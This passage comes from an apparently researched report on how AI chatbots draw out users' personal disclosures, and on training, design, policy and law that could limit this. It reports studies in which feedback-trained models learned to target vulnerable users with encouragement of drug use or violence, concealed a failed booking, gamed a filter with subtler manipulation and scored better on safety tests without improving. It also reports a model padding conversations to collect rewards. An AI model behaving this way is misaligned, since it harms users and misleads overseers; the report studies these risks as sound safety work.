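Testing only a single session could rank systems in the wrong order. Kaneko and colleagues simulated 300 users, each of whom had 80 sessions with an AI assistant that either could or could not consult its memory of earlier ones. They then tested how much a language model could infer from each assistant's accumulated record. In the early sessions, memory sometimes reduced what could be inferred, and with one model this lasted for up to about half of the sessions. Conversations with memory were shorter, so the record grew more slowly. Later, more could be inferred with memory than without it for all four models they tested, and the gap generally widened as the sessions went on.

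Memory increased disclosure mostly through the assistant's replies. Users' opening messages stated personal details about equally often with and without memory (21.2 and 20.5 per cent), but messages sent after the assistant had replied did so 18.5 per cent of the time with memory and 12.1 per cent without. The assistant tended to mention or assume things from earlier sessions, and users confirmed them or did not challenge them. Removing these mentions reduced later disclosure by about twice as much as their effect on the next message alone would predict. A developer who added up each reply's effect on the next message would therefore underestimate the total effect.

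These users were simulated, with the weaknesses that implies. In a pilot with eight real people, the assistant's record revealed more new attributes about each of them when memory was on, even though they had instructions not to state any. This gives the simulation some support, but eight people are far too few to estimate the size of the effect.

Kwok and colleagues offer a cheaper way to study the chatbot's side of a long relationship. They give a model the same current message after different scripted histories, so any consistent difference in its replies must come from the history. Models responded differently after more exposure to deep disclosures, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of a situation. Some of the difference remained several turns after the user returned to shallow subjects.

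For several behaviours, the models differed most consistently from human supporters when users drew back. This suggests adding a scenario to elicitation tests in which the user confides something and then changes the subject. A chatbot that lets the matter drop would be safer than one that returns to it, even if both had obtained the same information by then. But a script cannot reproduce a real person's months of attachment to a companion, so it can test only the chatbot's side of the relationship.

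To test the other half, a developer would have to follow real users. It could recruit people who already use a companion, randomly assign them to the current or new version, and measure their disclosure each week. The results would take months, longer than most developers would delay a release. Any pre-release score would have to be provisional, and the randomised comparison would have to continue among consenting users after release.

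When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from a persuasion study again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. But a company that has learned about someone's diagnosis still has it on record months later. A small effect per session is therefore more worrying for elicitation than for persuasion, because disclosures can accumulate for as long as the company keeps them.

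## How training and design could raise or limit it

A developer could train a chatbot to draw out more personal information without meaning to. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This score, called the reward, is rarely based on personal questions, but if asking them tends to raise it, the model will ask more of them.

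### Rewards from ratings

The usual way of training models on ratings seems to make them ask fewer questions. People or programs compare replies to the same message, and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) reports that such training made every model examined less likely to produce follow-up questions, clarifying questions and similar responses, regardless of the training method. The training data may be partly responsible, since only about 18 per cent of examples in UltraFeedback, a collection of rated replies, contained any question from the assistant. *STaR-GATE* (2024) offers the related explanation that training on single replies teaches a model to answer at once from whatever the prompt contains.

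A model can learn to ask more questions when the reward covers later turns. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trained a small Llama model by simulating how a conversation might continue after each reply, then scoring the conversation for task success, brevity and engagement. A clarifying question could therefore receive a high reward if the user's answer led to better work. After training only on coding help, the model asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions in an unrelated test, up from 16 per cent. It also did so on about 28 per cent of clear questions, up from about 10 per cent.

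In a study with 201 participants who wrote documents with an assistant, the model that asked more questions raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time they spent by 10.4 per cent, although one participant complained of having to repeat information. Wu and colleagues did not count personal questions. The tendency to ask questions spread from coding to another kind of task, so it might also spread to conversations about health or marriage, but this is conjecture.

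Training on user feedback may also teach models to single out users who reward harmful behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in several settings, including therapy-like conversations and travel booking. The models learned to encourage drug use or violence when a user wanted encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded this behaviour, a model learned to recognise them from cues about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

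If a model gets higher ratings by recognising vulnerable users, training could also teach it to ask questions that reveal who is vulnerable. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model had no need to ask, because the cues were present from the start and the therapy conversations lasted only one exchange. They did not measure whether models probed for personal facts. The closest behaviour they found was in the booking conversations, where a model sometimes hid a failed booking by continuing the conversation and asking for more information. This is some evidence that training on ratings can produce requests that do nothing for the user, but the claim that it could also produce intimate questions rests only on argument.

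### Rewards for longer or repeated use

Rewarding a chatbot for longer conversations or more return visits could train it to draw out personal disclosure. Ending each message with a question should prolong the conversation, and a personal question usually gives the user more to say than one about the weather. Someone who has confided in a chatbot also has a reason to return to it, since they won't have to explain their situation again. Each step is plausible, but nobody seems to have trained a chatbot on conversation length or return visits and then measured what its users disclosed.

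The closest evidence is an unwanted result in Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. They trained a model to teach simulated students and rewarded one version for every turn in which a second model could identify the student's learning style. Conversations grew longer and their quality fell. In one published example, though, the teacher asks how the student learns best, gets an immediate answer, and then keeps proposing stories. It didn't need to ask again, because every further turn earned a reward once the second model could identify the learning style.

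A reward for length may therefore produce padding rather than probing questions. A model can also learn to ask more questions without such a reward. The one that Wu and colleagues trained did so even though its reward penalised long conversations.

### Rewards for learning about the user

The clearest path from reward to questions runs through personalisation. A tutor that knows how a student learns can teach better, but an ordinary reward at the end of the lesson does little to show the model which early question helped. Wan and colleagues therefore added a "curiosity reward" for each turn that improved a second model's guess about the student:

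Curiosity reward = p(after the turn) − p(before the turn)

Here p is the probability that the second model assigns to the student's true learning style. Suppose there are two possible styles and p starts at 0.5. If the student mentions loving stories and p rises to 0.9, the teacher receives a curiosity reward of 0.4. A fluent explanation that reveals nothing about the student receives no curiosity reward.

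The model learned to ask about the student's preference in its first turn, while a model trained without the curiosity reward did not. A judging model preferred its conversations for personalisation in about 75 per cent of comparisons, but for overall quality in only 40 per cent. A variant that rewarded gains in the logarithm of p won about 74 per cent of comparisons on personalisation and 58 per cent on quality. So rewarding a model for learning about the user can make it ask more questions. But Wan and colleagues tested this only with simulated students and a harmless fact, and left privacy to future work.

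They also cite a theorem under which this kind of reward speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best, which would prevent the curiosity reward from encouraging more questions than the lesson justified. However, the theorem concerns conversations that never end. For a finite one, it holds only if training subtracts the accumulated curiosity reward when the conversation stops. Without that subtraction, the curiosity rewards add up to the total rise in p, and a model that finishes knowing more about the user scores higher even if the knowledge did not help the lesson.

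A model's questions depend on what its reward requires it to predict. In a second task, Wan and colleagues gave simulated users 20 attributes, such as age, occupation and physical limitations, only five of which affected the right exercise advice. A reward for predicting the right advice encourages questions about those five, whereas a reward for predicting the whole profile would encourage questions about all 20. The task would make a good test of excess disclosure, but their results for it come from a scripted agent, not a trained model.

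### A penalty on excess disclosure

A developer could counter these pressures by making unnecessary disclosure costly during training. One possible objective is:

Training reward = T − λ × max(0, E − A)

T is the reward for doing the task well, and E is excess disclosure, weighted for sensitivity as in the pre-release test. A is the amount of excess disclosure allowed without penalty, and λ is the penalty for each point above A. The allowance leaves room for ordinary friendly talk and for mistakes in judging what a task needed.

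The following numbers are invented to illustrate how the objective applies to the conversation about the promotion. The allowance is 2 and λ is 0.5. As before, the diagnosis and the fact that nobody at work knows about it count for 8 points of excess disclosure.

| What the chatbot does | Task reward | Excess disclosure | Penalty | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives advice without asking anything | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
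| Asks what makes the user hesitate | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Also asks whether something specific has changed | 8.5 | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |

Without the penalty, training would favour the third approach over the second, because knowing the diagnosis improves the advice slightly. The penalty reverses that preference, but if λ were below about 0.08, the third approach would still win. Training with the penalty still doesn't favour the chatbot that asks nothing, because its advice is worse. A developer could raise λ during training while average excess disclosure stayed above the allowance, then lower it afterwards.

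If a training penalty counted everything a user disclosed, a user who opened with a diagnosis would reduce the reward whatever the chatbot did next, and the model might learn to discourage people who want to talk about such things. It would be better to generate several replies to the same message, count only what the user discloses after each one, and compare the replies. Information the user had already volunteered would then give no reply an advantage.

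The model might also learn to score well on the measure without protecting the user, for example by drawing out hints that the software does not count and inferring the rest. Williams and colleagues found something similar when they used a language model to filter problematic conversations out of training. The filter helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, yet it improved the model's scores on safety tests. A developer using a disclosure penalty would therefore need a test that played no part in training, preferably with human participants and raters.

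Nobody appears to have trained a chatbot on this objective. Training takes many thousands of conversations, so most of the users would have to be simulated, and simulated users often volunteer information too readily. A model trained with them might learn to avoid harmless questions that real people would answer briefly.

### Training on contextual integrity

Researchers have trained models to handle personal information appropriately, but mainly when sharing it. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow the norms of the setting in which they act for a user. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation that includes this work, explains that the method used 729 examples written by GPT-4, each containing a task, the facts it required and facts the model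 should not share. To book an event, for example, the model might need to give a name, a date and the number of guests, but withhold medical history and personal finances.

The model first reasoned about whether sharing each fact was appropriate and then wrote its message. Its reward was the fraction of required facts it included minus the fraction of restricted facts it included. For example, a message with all three required facts and one of the two restricted facts would get a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The table gives the percentage of test examples that met each standard before and after training.

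| Model | Included every required fact | Left out every restricted fact | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 79.7 | 38.1 → 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.3 → 82.8 | 38.8 → 89.1 | 24.5 → 73.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.5 → 67.2 | 46.9 → 75.0 | 29.7 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.2 → 64.1 | 51.6 → 78.1 | 37.5 → 50.0 |

The test set had only 73 examples, so changes of a few points mean little, but most of these gains are much larger. The training also helped on PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. The share of the 7B Qwen model's helpful responses that leaked sensitive information fell from 52.4 to 33.9 per cent, while average helpfulness stayed about the same.

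Lan and colleagues did not test whether the model asked for too much personal information. The facts were already in its prompt, and the reward depended only on its final answer. A model that asked someone about an illness and then left the illness out of the booking would get the full reward. The examples could be adapted by giving the facts to a simulated user instead, then rewarding the model for each required fact it obtained and penalizing it for each restricted one.

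Such a reward would also need a good way to decide what counts as excessive. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, criticise Lan and colleagues' keyword matching for leaving out human judgement. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who compared AI agents' messages and explained which ones leaked private information. A scoring model then used the annotations and explanations to judge new messages during training. Annotators agreed about leaks in 78 per cent of cases, so people share these norms to a fair degree but not completely. This work again concerns what agents reveal, rather than what they draw out of users.

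*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) also checks whether a shopping agent has described personal circumstances that its customer doesn't have. This is useful because a privacy score based only on leaks would not penalise an agent for making up such details.

Two benchmarks come closer to testing requests for information. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) includes a test of whether an agent that operates a phone requests access to data its task doesn't need. *PrivacySkills* (2026) examines whether agents get information from confidential records, from public sources or by asking the user. Both treat acquiring information as a decision separate from using it, and training against elicitation would have to make the same distinction. Neither tests how a conversation leads someone to confide.

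Instructing a model to respect privacy may not be enough. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes research in which GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1 to 9.6 per cent as its use grew from one task to 40. Instructions to be careful led models to share everything or nothing. If the same happened when models ask for information, a cautious system prompt might stop a chatbot from asking for details it needs, or barely change its behaviour.

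### Ruling out invented experiences

A narrower rule would forbid a chatbot from claiming personal experiences. It would be much easier to enforce than a limit on excess disclosure, because a checking program can recognise a chatbot's claim to have been divorced without knowing anything about the user or what the task requires. The rule would also make chatbots more honest, which may be the better reason for adopting it.

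A rule limiting a chatbot's self-disclosure would probably have a modest effect on how much users disclose. In the reciprocity experiments, a chatbot's self-disclosure seemed to make people's answers longer or more concrete but not clearly more intimate. The rule would also not restrict sympathy, flattery or follow-up questions.

A useful rule against chatbots inventing experiences of their own would also have to cover invented acquaintances, because a chatbot could tell stories about other people's experiences instead, as the reciprocal chatbots in the King's College trial did. The rule would need an exception for fiction the user has asked for. Companion characters are a difficult case, because a user who chose a character with a sad past may know that the past is fictional and still reveal real secrets in response.

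### Giving users more control

Design can also help users notice what they are disclosing. Many services rely on a notice that people accept with a click. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that this undermines the legal principle that companies should collect only the data they need. A warning at the moment of disclosure could be more useful, because the user can still see what the task requires and change the message.

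Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo tested a privacy warning with ten computer science students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026). The students summarised emails, searched contracts and did similar tasks on a copy of ChatGPT's interface. In the first session, eight of them showed no sign of considering privacy. In the second, a panel interrupted messages that contained details such as names or addresses, and offered to remove the details, replace them with fake ones or make them more general. Nine students tried to send such details, and eight of the nine anonymised at least some.

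The students mostly decided what to remove by asking whether the task needed it, which is close to the definition of excess disclosure. Convenience mattered too. One student said they would not normally anonymise anything but did so because the panel made it easy. Most kept the chatbot's memory on because it saved them from repeating instructions and they expected better answers.

The panel was designed to ignore some sensitive details, including health and financial information, and only one student looked for what it had missed. Another stopped anonymising altogether after switching off memory and the use of conversations for training. A control can therefore make people less careful about risks it doesn't cover. All ten students had the panel only in their second session, so practice may explain some of the change, and the documents contained invented details instead of the students' own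 secrets. The study offers useful ideas about how people reason, but it can't show how much a panel would reduce intimate disclosure.

*Protecting Users From Themselves* proposes a more active tool that rewrites users' prompts before they reach the chatbot. In its user study, even people who considered themselves privacy-conscious revealed sensitive information indirectly. A tool that recognises only names and numbers would miss many such disclosures.

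Editing a transcript afterwards gives people more time to reconsider. In the study of 188 people by Li and colleagues, those who edited with AI help removed 41.2 per cent of the identifying details from their interviews, while the number rose by 2.6 per cent among those who edited without it.

Comparing the final transcripts may exaggerate the effect of editing. The AI-assisted group's transcripts contained 0.107 identifying details per message, against 0.247 in the group that could not edit. But if people removed 41.2 per cent of the identifying details, the AI-assisted group started with about 0.18 per message, assuming that both figures count details in the same way. Nearly half of the gap would then have existed before editing. The groups may have differed by chance, or people may have been more careful because the consent form told them about the privacy check.

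The tool also worked better for removing identifying details than intimate ones. People with AI help edited 48 per cent of their messages about education, the first subject, and 13 to 15 per cent of those about their jobs and their use of AI in interviews. They edited almost none of their messages on the last three subjects, which included hiding their use of AI. Those messages contained fewer names and dates, though they may have been the most embarrassing. People who had disclosed the most identifying details removed a smaller proportion of them (36 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for those who had disclosed the fewest). Editing also comes too late for users worried about the company itself, unless the company deletes the original.

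These tools leave the chatbot's own behaviour unchanged. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, try to change it by giving companions instructions about when to use what they remember. They interviewed 14 users of AI companions and other virtual characters. Some complained that companions brought up old troubles at bad moments. One user, who had been in a low mood two days earlier, was happily singing karaoke when a companion asked if they were all right. Others were disappointed when a companion forgot something they had deliberately told it.

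In the resulting procedure, a companion checks whether a remembered fact is still true, whether the user permits its use, whether it would improve the reply, whether this is a good moment, and how much it can conclude from the fact. The companion then ignores the fact, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks permission. If the user has closed a subject, the procedure also forbids returning to it through hints, metaphors or "topic-adjacent probing". This last rule is the most relevant to elicitation because it covers steering as well as direct questions.

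Guo and colleagues tested the procedure on 80 invented scenarios with five models. Two language models, used as judges, chose its replies more often than replies produced under brief ordinary instructions, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points. In a smaller test with two models, the comparison prompt included the same general advice about conversation and left out only the rules about memory, and the margins shrank to about 6 and 8 points. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from the general advice.

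No users judged the replies, and each scenario ended after one reply, so the test did not measure what people would have disclosed next. In the simulation by Kaneko and colleagues, removing an assistant's references to earlier sessions reduced later disclosure, which gives some reason to expect a reduction here too. But restraint can also lead the assistant to ask new questions. In one scenario, a user who had mentioned two sources of stress complained of losing sleep over "that thing". The ordinary reply offered both as possibilities, while the reply written under the procedure asked the user to say which event they meant. A companion that uses its memory too little may make people confide the same thing twice.

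### Whether limits would make chatbots worse listeners

Any limit on elicitation risks losing something people value, because the sympathy and follow-up questions that can extract a secret can also make someone feel understood. AI systems may also need to know about users to answer them safely, since a sympathetic reply that comforts one person could be dangerous for another who is thinking about suicide. Wu, Sun and colleagues, in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, tested six language models on 14,000 scenarios about subjects such as health, money and relationships. Giving a model the user's background raised the average safety rating of its answers from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5.

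That improvement is partly built into the measure, because one of the three ratings was for how well an answer fitted the user's situation, and a model can hardly do well on that without knowing the situation. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) found the same pattern in eight models that also process images, with the largest gaps in ratings for personalisation and for reasoning about the user's circumstances. More background can also make answers less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that remembered personal details can make a harmful request look legitimate. Still, it seems clear that a chatbot sometimes needs to know more than the user first tells it.

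A system may not need to know much more about a user. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* also describes a system that chooses the most useful facts to ask for and stops when it has enough. It improved safety ratings by up to 31.6 per cent while asking an average of only 2.7 questions. Good listening and elicitation may be largely the same skill, but a system can use that skill and still stop when further answers would add little. The disclosure penalty would not apply to the useful questions, because their answers are not excess disclosure.

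This reply works less well for people who discover during a conversation that they want to talk. In the illustration, the chatbot learns from the penalty not to ask whether something specific has changed, so the user with multiple sclerosis might leave with decent career advice and still have told nobody. The chatbot could say that the user is welcome to talk about anything else that is weighing on them. Even this open invitation is not neutral, since telling people that they are free not to answer was part of the successful interviewing approach that CREST described. Developers have to choose between missing some helpful conversations and prompting some disclosures that people regret.

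When someone hints at suicide or abuse, a chatbot needs to ask about it directly, even if the conversation began with a CV. The training reward should therefore exempt such questions from the penalty and impose a larger penalty for failing to ask. It is hard to decide what counts as a hint. If ordinary tiredness is enough, the exemption will let a chatbot question almost anyone about their mental health. Training and testing should include pairs of similar conversations, one with real warning signs and one without, so that a model can't do well by always asking or never asking. The service can use an answer to provide help without keeping it in permanent memory.

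A fixed cap on personal questions would be simpler, but it would miss a lot of elicitation because statements also prompt disclosure. In the Tsinghua trial, chatbots that made inaccurate remarks for users to correct obtained the targeted information more often than the baseline chatbot did. In the promotion conversation, the remark that the past year sounded hard to deal with alone may have prompted as much disclosure as the question that followed it. Training under a cap could teach a model to replace questions with such remarks, or to pack several questions into one.

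If training penalises a model for what users disclose, it penalises a statement that draws out a diagnosis as much as a question that does, so the model can't avoid the penalty by replacing questions with statements. But this works only if the simulated users in training respond to statements as real people would, and there is little evidence that they do. A loose cap on questions could still serve as a backstop, since counting questions requires no simulation. The developer would then have to check with real participants that unnecessary disclosures fell along with the number of questions. If only the number of questions fell, the model would probably have learned to get the same information with statements.

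## What developers' policies and laws say

A developer could train a model to elicit less personal disclosure and test whether it does. The developer's own published policies and the law determine whether it has to. Most of these policies and laws restrict how a company may store, use or share what a user has already disclosed. Fewer restrict what a chatbot may do to get the information.

### Safety frameworks

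The leading developers publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) do not include drawing out personal information among the capabilities they track.

Google's policy comes closest to covering these systems, with a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, in a way likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Disclosing a secret is a behaviour, so a chatbot that could get thousands of officials to reveal their passwords might qualify. A chatbot that led lonely users to describe their marriages would not qualify, because the harm, though real,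 would not be severe in Google's sense. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

Google recommends less protection against theft for a highly manipulative model than for one that could automate AI research. It reasons that manipulation would do harm more slowly and that society could defend itself. This makes more sense for persuasion than for drawing out personal information, because someone who learns that a chatbot misled them can change their mind but can't take back a diagnosis they told it.

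The April 2026 version of Google's framework also introduced lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. So far the lower thresholds cover weapons, AI research and misalignment, and Google says it may add others. Elicitation would fit better at this level than under harmful manipulation.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. The first version listed it beside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, while the new one has three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

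Limits on campaigning do not address chatbots that collect secrets. Investigations could catch a company that used a covert system prompt like those in the King's College trial, but probably only after people had talked to the chatbot. Protection against elicitation therefore depends mainly on the rules for model behaviour.

The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy treats manipulation only as a propensity. Evidence that a model does not tend to manipulate users can help show that it will not commit sabotage. Anthropic limits the policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

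These frameworks can reasonably leave out elicitation if they are meant only for catastrophes, because most excess disclosure harms one person at a time. The strongest argument for including it is espionage, where a few disclosures could do great damage. But no published experiment has shown that a chatbot can get secrets out of people who have training and strong reasons to keep them. A developer could test for this ability without first deciding that it belongs in the same risk category as biological weapons.

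### Behaviour documents

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents on how their models should behave in ordinary use, which are more relevant to propensity. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the company's document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. The new version is organised around five values, including human agency and care.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a section on how models should use memories and earlier conversations, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In one example, described by Loupia in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026), a user tells ChatGPT about a pregnancy in one conversation and later asks it to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. ChatGPT should not mention the pregnancy in that message. The example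 applies contextual integrity to the later use of a disclosure, but does not address whether ChatGPT should have asked the question that led to it.

Valuing human agency could support a limit on questions that draw out intimate disclosure, because a person led to say more than they meant to has had less control over what they disclose. But valuing care could support asking these questions, since a caring listener asks what is wrong. A developer would need more specific guidance to settle the conflict, perhaps with an example in which the user hesitates and the model drops the subject.

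The Model Spec also gives companies that build on OpenAI's models a lot of freedom. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) committed to protecting privacy and to not allowing its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. It also acknowledged that users may not know what instructions a company has given a chatbot, and may not share the company's goals. It still gave companies this freedom, partly because it expected those that restrict users too much to lose customers. Competition is a weak protection against covert collection, because users can't leave a service over something they haven't noticed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice.

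These documents describe aims rather than results. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

OpenAI tests for a related problem, emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for it, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that responses falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations dropped by 65 to 80 per cent. In August 2026 it clarified how models should relate to teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes*. But reliance and disclosure don't always occur together, since someone may reveal a great deal in a single conversation and never return, or depend on a chatbot for daily company while telling it nothing secret. A model trained to respond to distress with more care might even lead people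 to disclose more.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses commitments about what the company trains its models to do, including one about time spent in the product that does not benefit the user. That commitment is relevant to the worry that a model rewarded for long conversations could learn to ask personal questions. Its effect depends on what OpenAI counts as a benefit, since a user may value a long and very personal conversation.

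Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) comes closer to a rule on drawing out personal disclosures. It tells Claude not to manipulate users and not to help the companies that deploy it take illegal action against users, including unauthorised data collection. It also asks Claude, when giving emotional support, to care about whether the person has other sources of help. Under these rules, Claude should probably refuse a system prompt that tells it to gather users' medical details for a fraudster. It is less clear whether Claude should refuse a shop that wants a friendly chatbot to learn about its customers' lives, because that may be legal.

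Companies' privacy policies don't usually distinguish disclosures that an AI system drew out from those that users volunteered. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, for example, has a category for personal data that users provide directly. That category would include both a diagnosis that a user mentions after two sympathetic questions and one that the user volunteers in the first message.

### Laws

The table lists the main duties under six laws and proposals, with two rows for the GDPR. It shows the American state laws as first enacted and the Chinese rules as the regulator proposed them in December 2025.

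| Rule | Main duty | Who must comply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, data minimisation (EU) | Process only the personal data necessary for the stated purpose | Organisations that decide how to use people's data | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| GDPR, special categories (EU) | Do not process data on health, sex life, religion and similar matters unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent | The same organisations | The same |
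| AI Act, Article 5 (EU) | Do not use manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | Companies that supply or use AI systems | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| SB 243 (California) | Tell users that a companion is artificial if they could be misled; have a procedure for suicidal users; give minors extra protection | Operators of companion chatbots | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
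| AI companion law (New York) | Remind users that they are not talking to a human; detect and respond to signs of suicide or self-harm | Operators of AI companions | Up to $15,000 a day |
| Draft measures on human-like interactive AI (China) | Do not induce or extract confidential or sensitive information | Providers of such services to the public in China | Warnings, orders to make corrections and suspension, where no other law sets a penalty |
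| FTC Act, section 5 (United States) | Do not engage in unfair or deceptive practices | Most businesses | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it |

**The European Union.** The GDPR covers collecting personal data as well as storing it. If a careers chatbot asks about illness and the company has no purpose that requires an answer, recording the answer could break the data minimisation rule. However, the rule judges necessity by the company's purpose, whereas excess disclosure depends on the user's purpose. A company that offers an AI companion could say that its purpose is to provide a friend who knows the user well, which would make almost any personal detail seem necessary. The GDPR does require purposes to be specific, so a regulator could challenge one this broad.

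The rules on special categories would cover the diagnosis in the promotion example. A company that relies on explicit consent can't know in advance that a conversation about a promotion will turn to multiple sclerosis. It could ask for consent when the subject comes up, but by then the user has typed the diagnosis. Asking for consent before the chatbot asks a health question would work better, and might also make the user think about whether to answer.

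In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the AI companion Replika, €5 million under the GDPR. The authority objected to Luka's legal basis for processing data, its privacy notice and its lack of effective age checks. The fine was not based on how Replika got people to disclose personal information.

The AI Act's ban on manipulation, which has applied since February 2025, covers the conversation itself. It prohibits techniques that impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to make one they would not otherwise have made. Choosing to reveal a secret could be such a decision. The ban would seem to cover a chatbot that promised confidentiality while passing bank details to a fraudster. It probably would not cover a friendly assistant that asked one more question than it should have, because that technique is hardly manipulative and significant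 harm is unlikely.

The ban also requires evidence of causation, which a transcript alone rarely provides. Randomised comparisons like those for pre-release testing could help, but they show a system's average effect, not why a particular person confided.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion partly as a system that asks unprompted questions about emotions, beyond what a direct reply requires. This definition determines which systems the law covers, but the law does not limit such questions. At the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human.

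These reminders could easily fail to reduce disclosure, because telling people they were talking to a machine had little average effect in the experiments and may even make them more open about shameful subjects. It would be more useful to remind users that the company keeps the conversation and that its staff may read it.

California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires a notice that the chatbot is an AI only when a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, though users known to be minors must also get a reminder every three hours. The law's other main duties concern suicide and sexual content. These duties regulate conversation, which weakens the argument that legislators should regulate only data. However, they do not stop a companion chatbot from asking users for secrets.

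In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures containing the most direct rule on eliciting disclosure. They barred providers from inducing or extracting confidential or sensitive information. They also barred providers from using "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions. The Chinese wording of the first ban puts "sensitive" next to a term for classified material, so it may have been aimed more at state secrets than at users' private lives. If it does cover private information, it would apply to an AI companion that steered someone towards revealing an illness.

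The draft also required providers to get consent before passing users' conversations to others, and separate consent before training models on them, unless another law allowed it.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to provide information about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm, especially to children, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and these orders created no new rules for chatbots.

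The FTC's ordinary power over deceptive practices could still cover some elicitation. The reciprocal chatbots in the King's College trial assured users of confidentiality. If a company sold the transcripts while its chatbot gave that assurance, it would be making a false promise to consumers, and the FTC would not have to decide whether the chatbot had asked too many questions. Sympathy and follow-up questions would be much harder to challenge this way, because they need not contain any false statement.

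### What can happen to a disclosure

Users focused on a chatbot's reply may not think about the record of their conversation. Companies can keep that record for longer than users expect or use it for advertising, and they may have to give it to a court.

A court can require a company to keep conversations that users have deleted. In May 2025 a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. Users who had confided something believing they could delete it could not have foreseen the order, and most had nothing to do with the case.

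Companies may also have good reasons to keep records. Anthropic reports that it has completed an internal review of how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Without some record of what happened, a developer can't monitor for misuse, such as a company using a model to collect secrets. A rule requiring immediate deletion would protect users' disclosures but make covert elicitation harder to detect.

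Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and advertisements they see. The change took effect that December in most countries, though not at first in the European Union or the United Kingdom. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to select advertisements. This excludes many intimate disclosures, but may not exclude those about loneliness or a failing marriage.

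In the same copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the news organisations suing it a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. A higher-ranking judge upheld the order in January 2026. The organisations wanted evidence about copyright, and the court restricted who could see the conversations. But Zhan and colleagues found with their own transcripts that a sequence of ordinary facts can identify someone even without a name. Conversations with a chatbot also generally lack the legal privilege that protects those with a lawyer or therapist.

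### Regulating data or conversation

Some of these harms could be prevented by barring companies from keeping, selling or reusing intimate disclosures, without changing what chatbots say. How a company obtained a disclosure would then matter less. Such a rule would also protect people who volunteer their secrets, whom a rule on elicitation would not cover. It would be easier to enforce too, because an auditor can check whether a company deleted a record or sent it to an advertiser, but would struggle to judge whether a sympathetic remark went too far.

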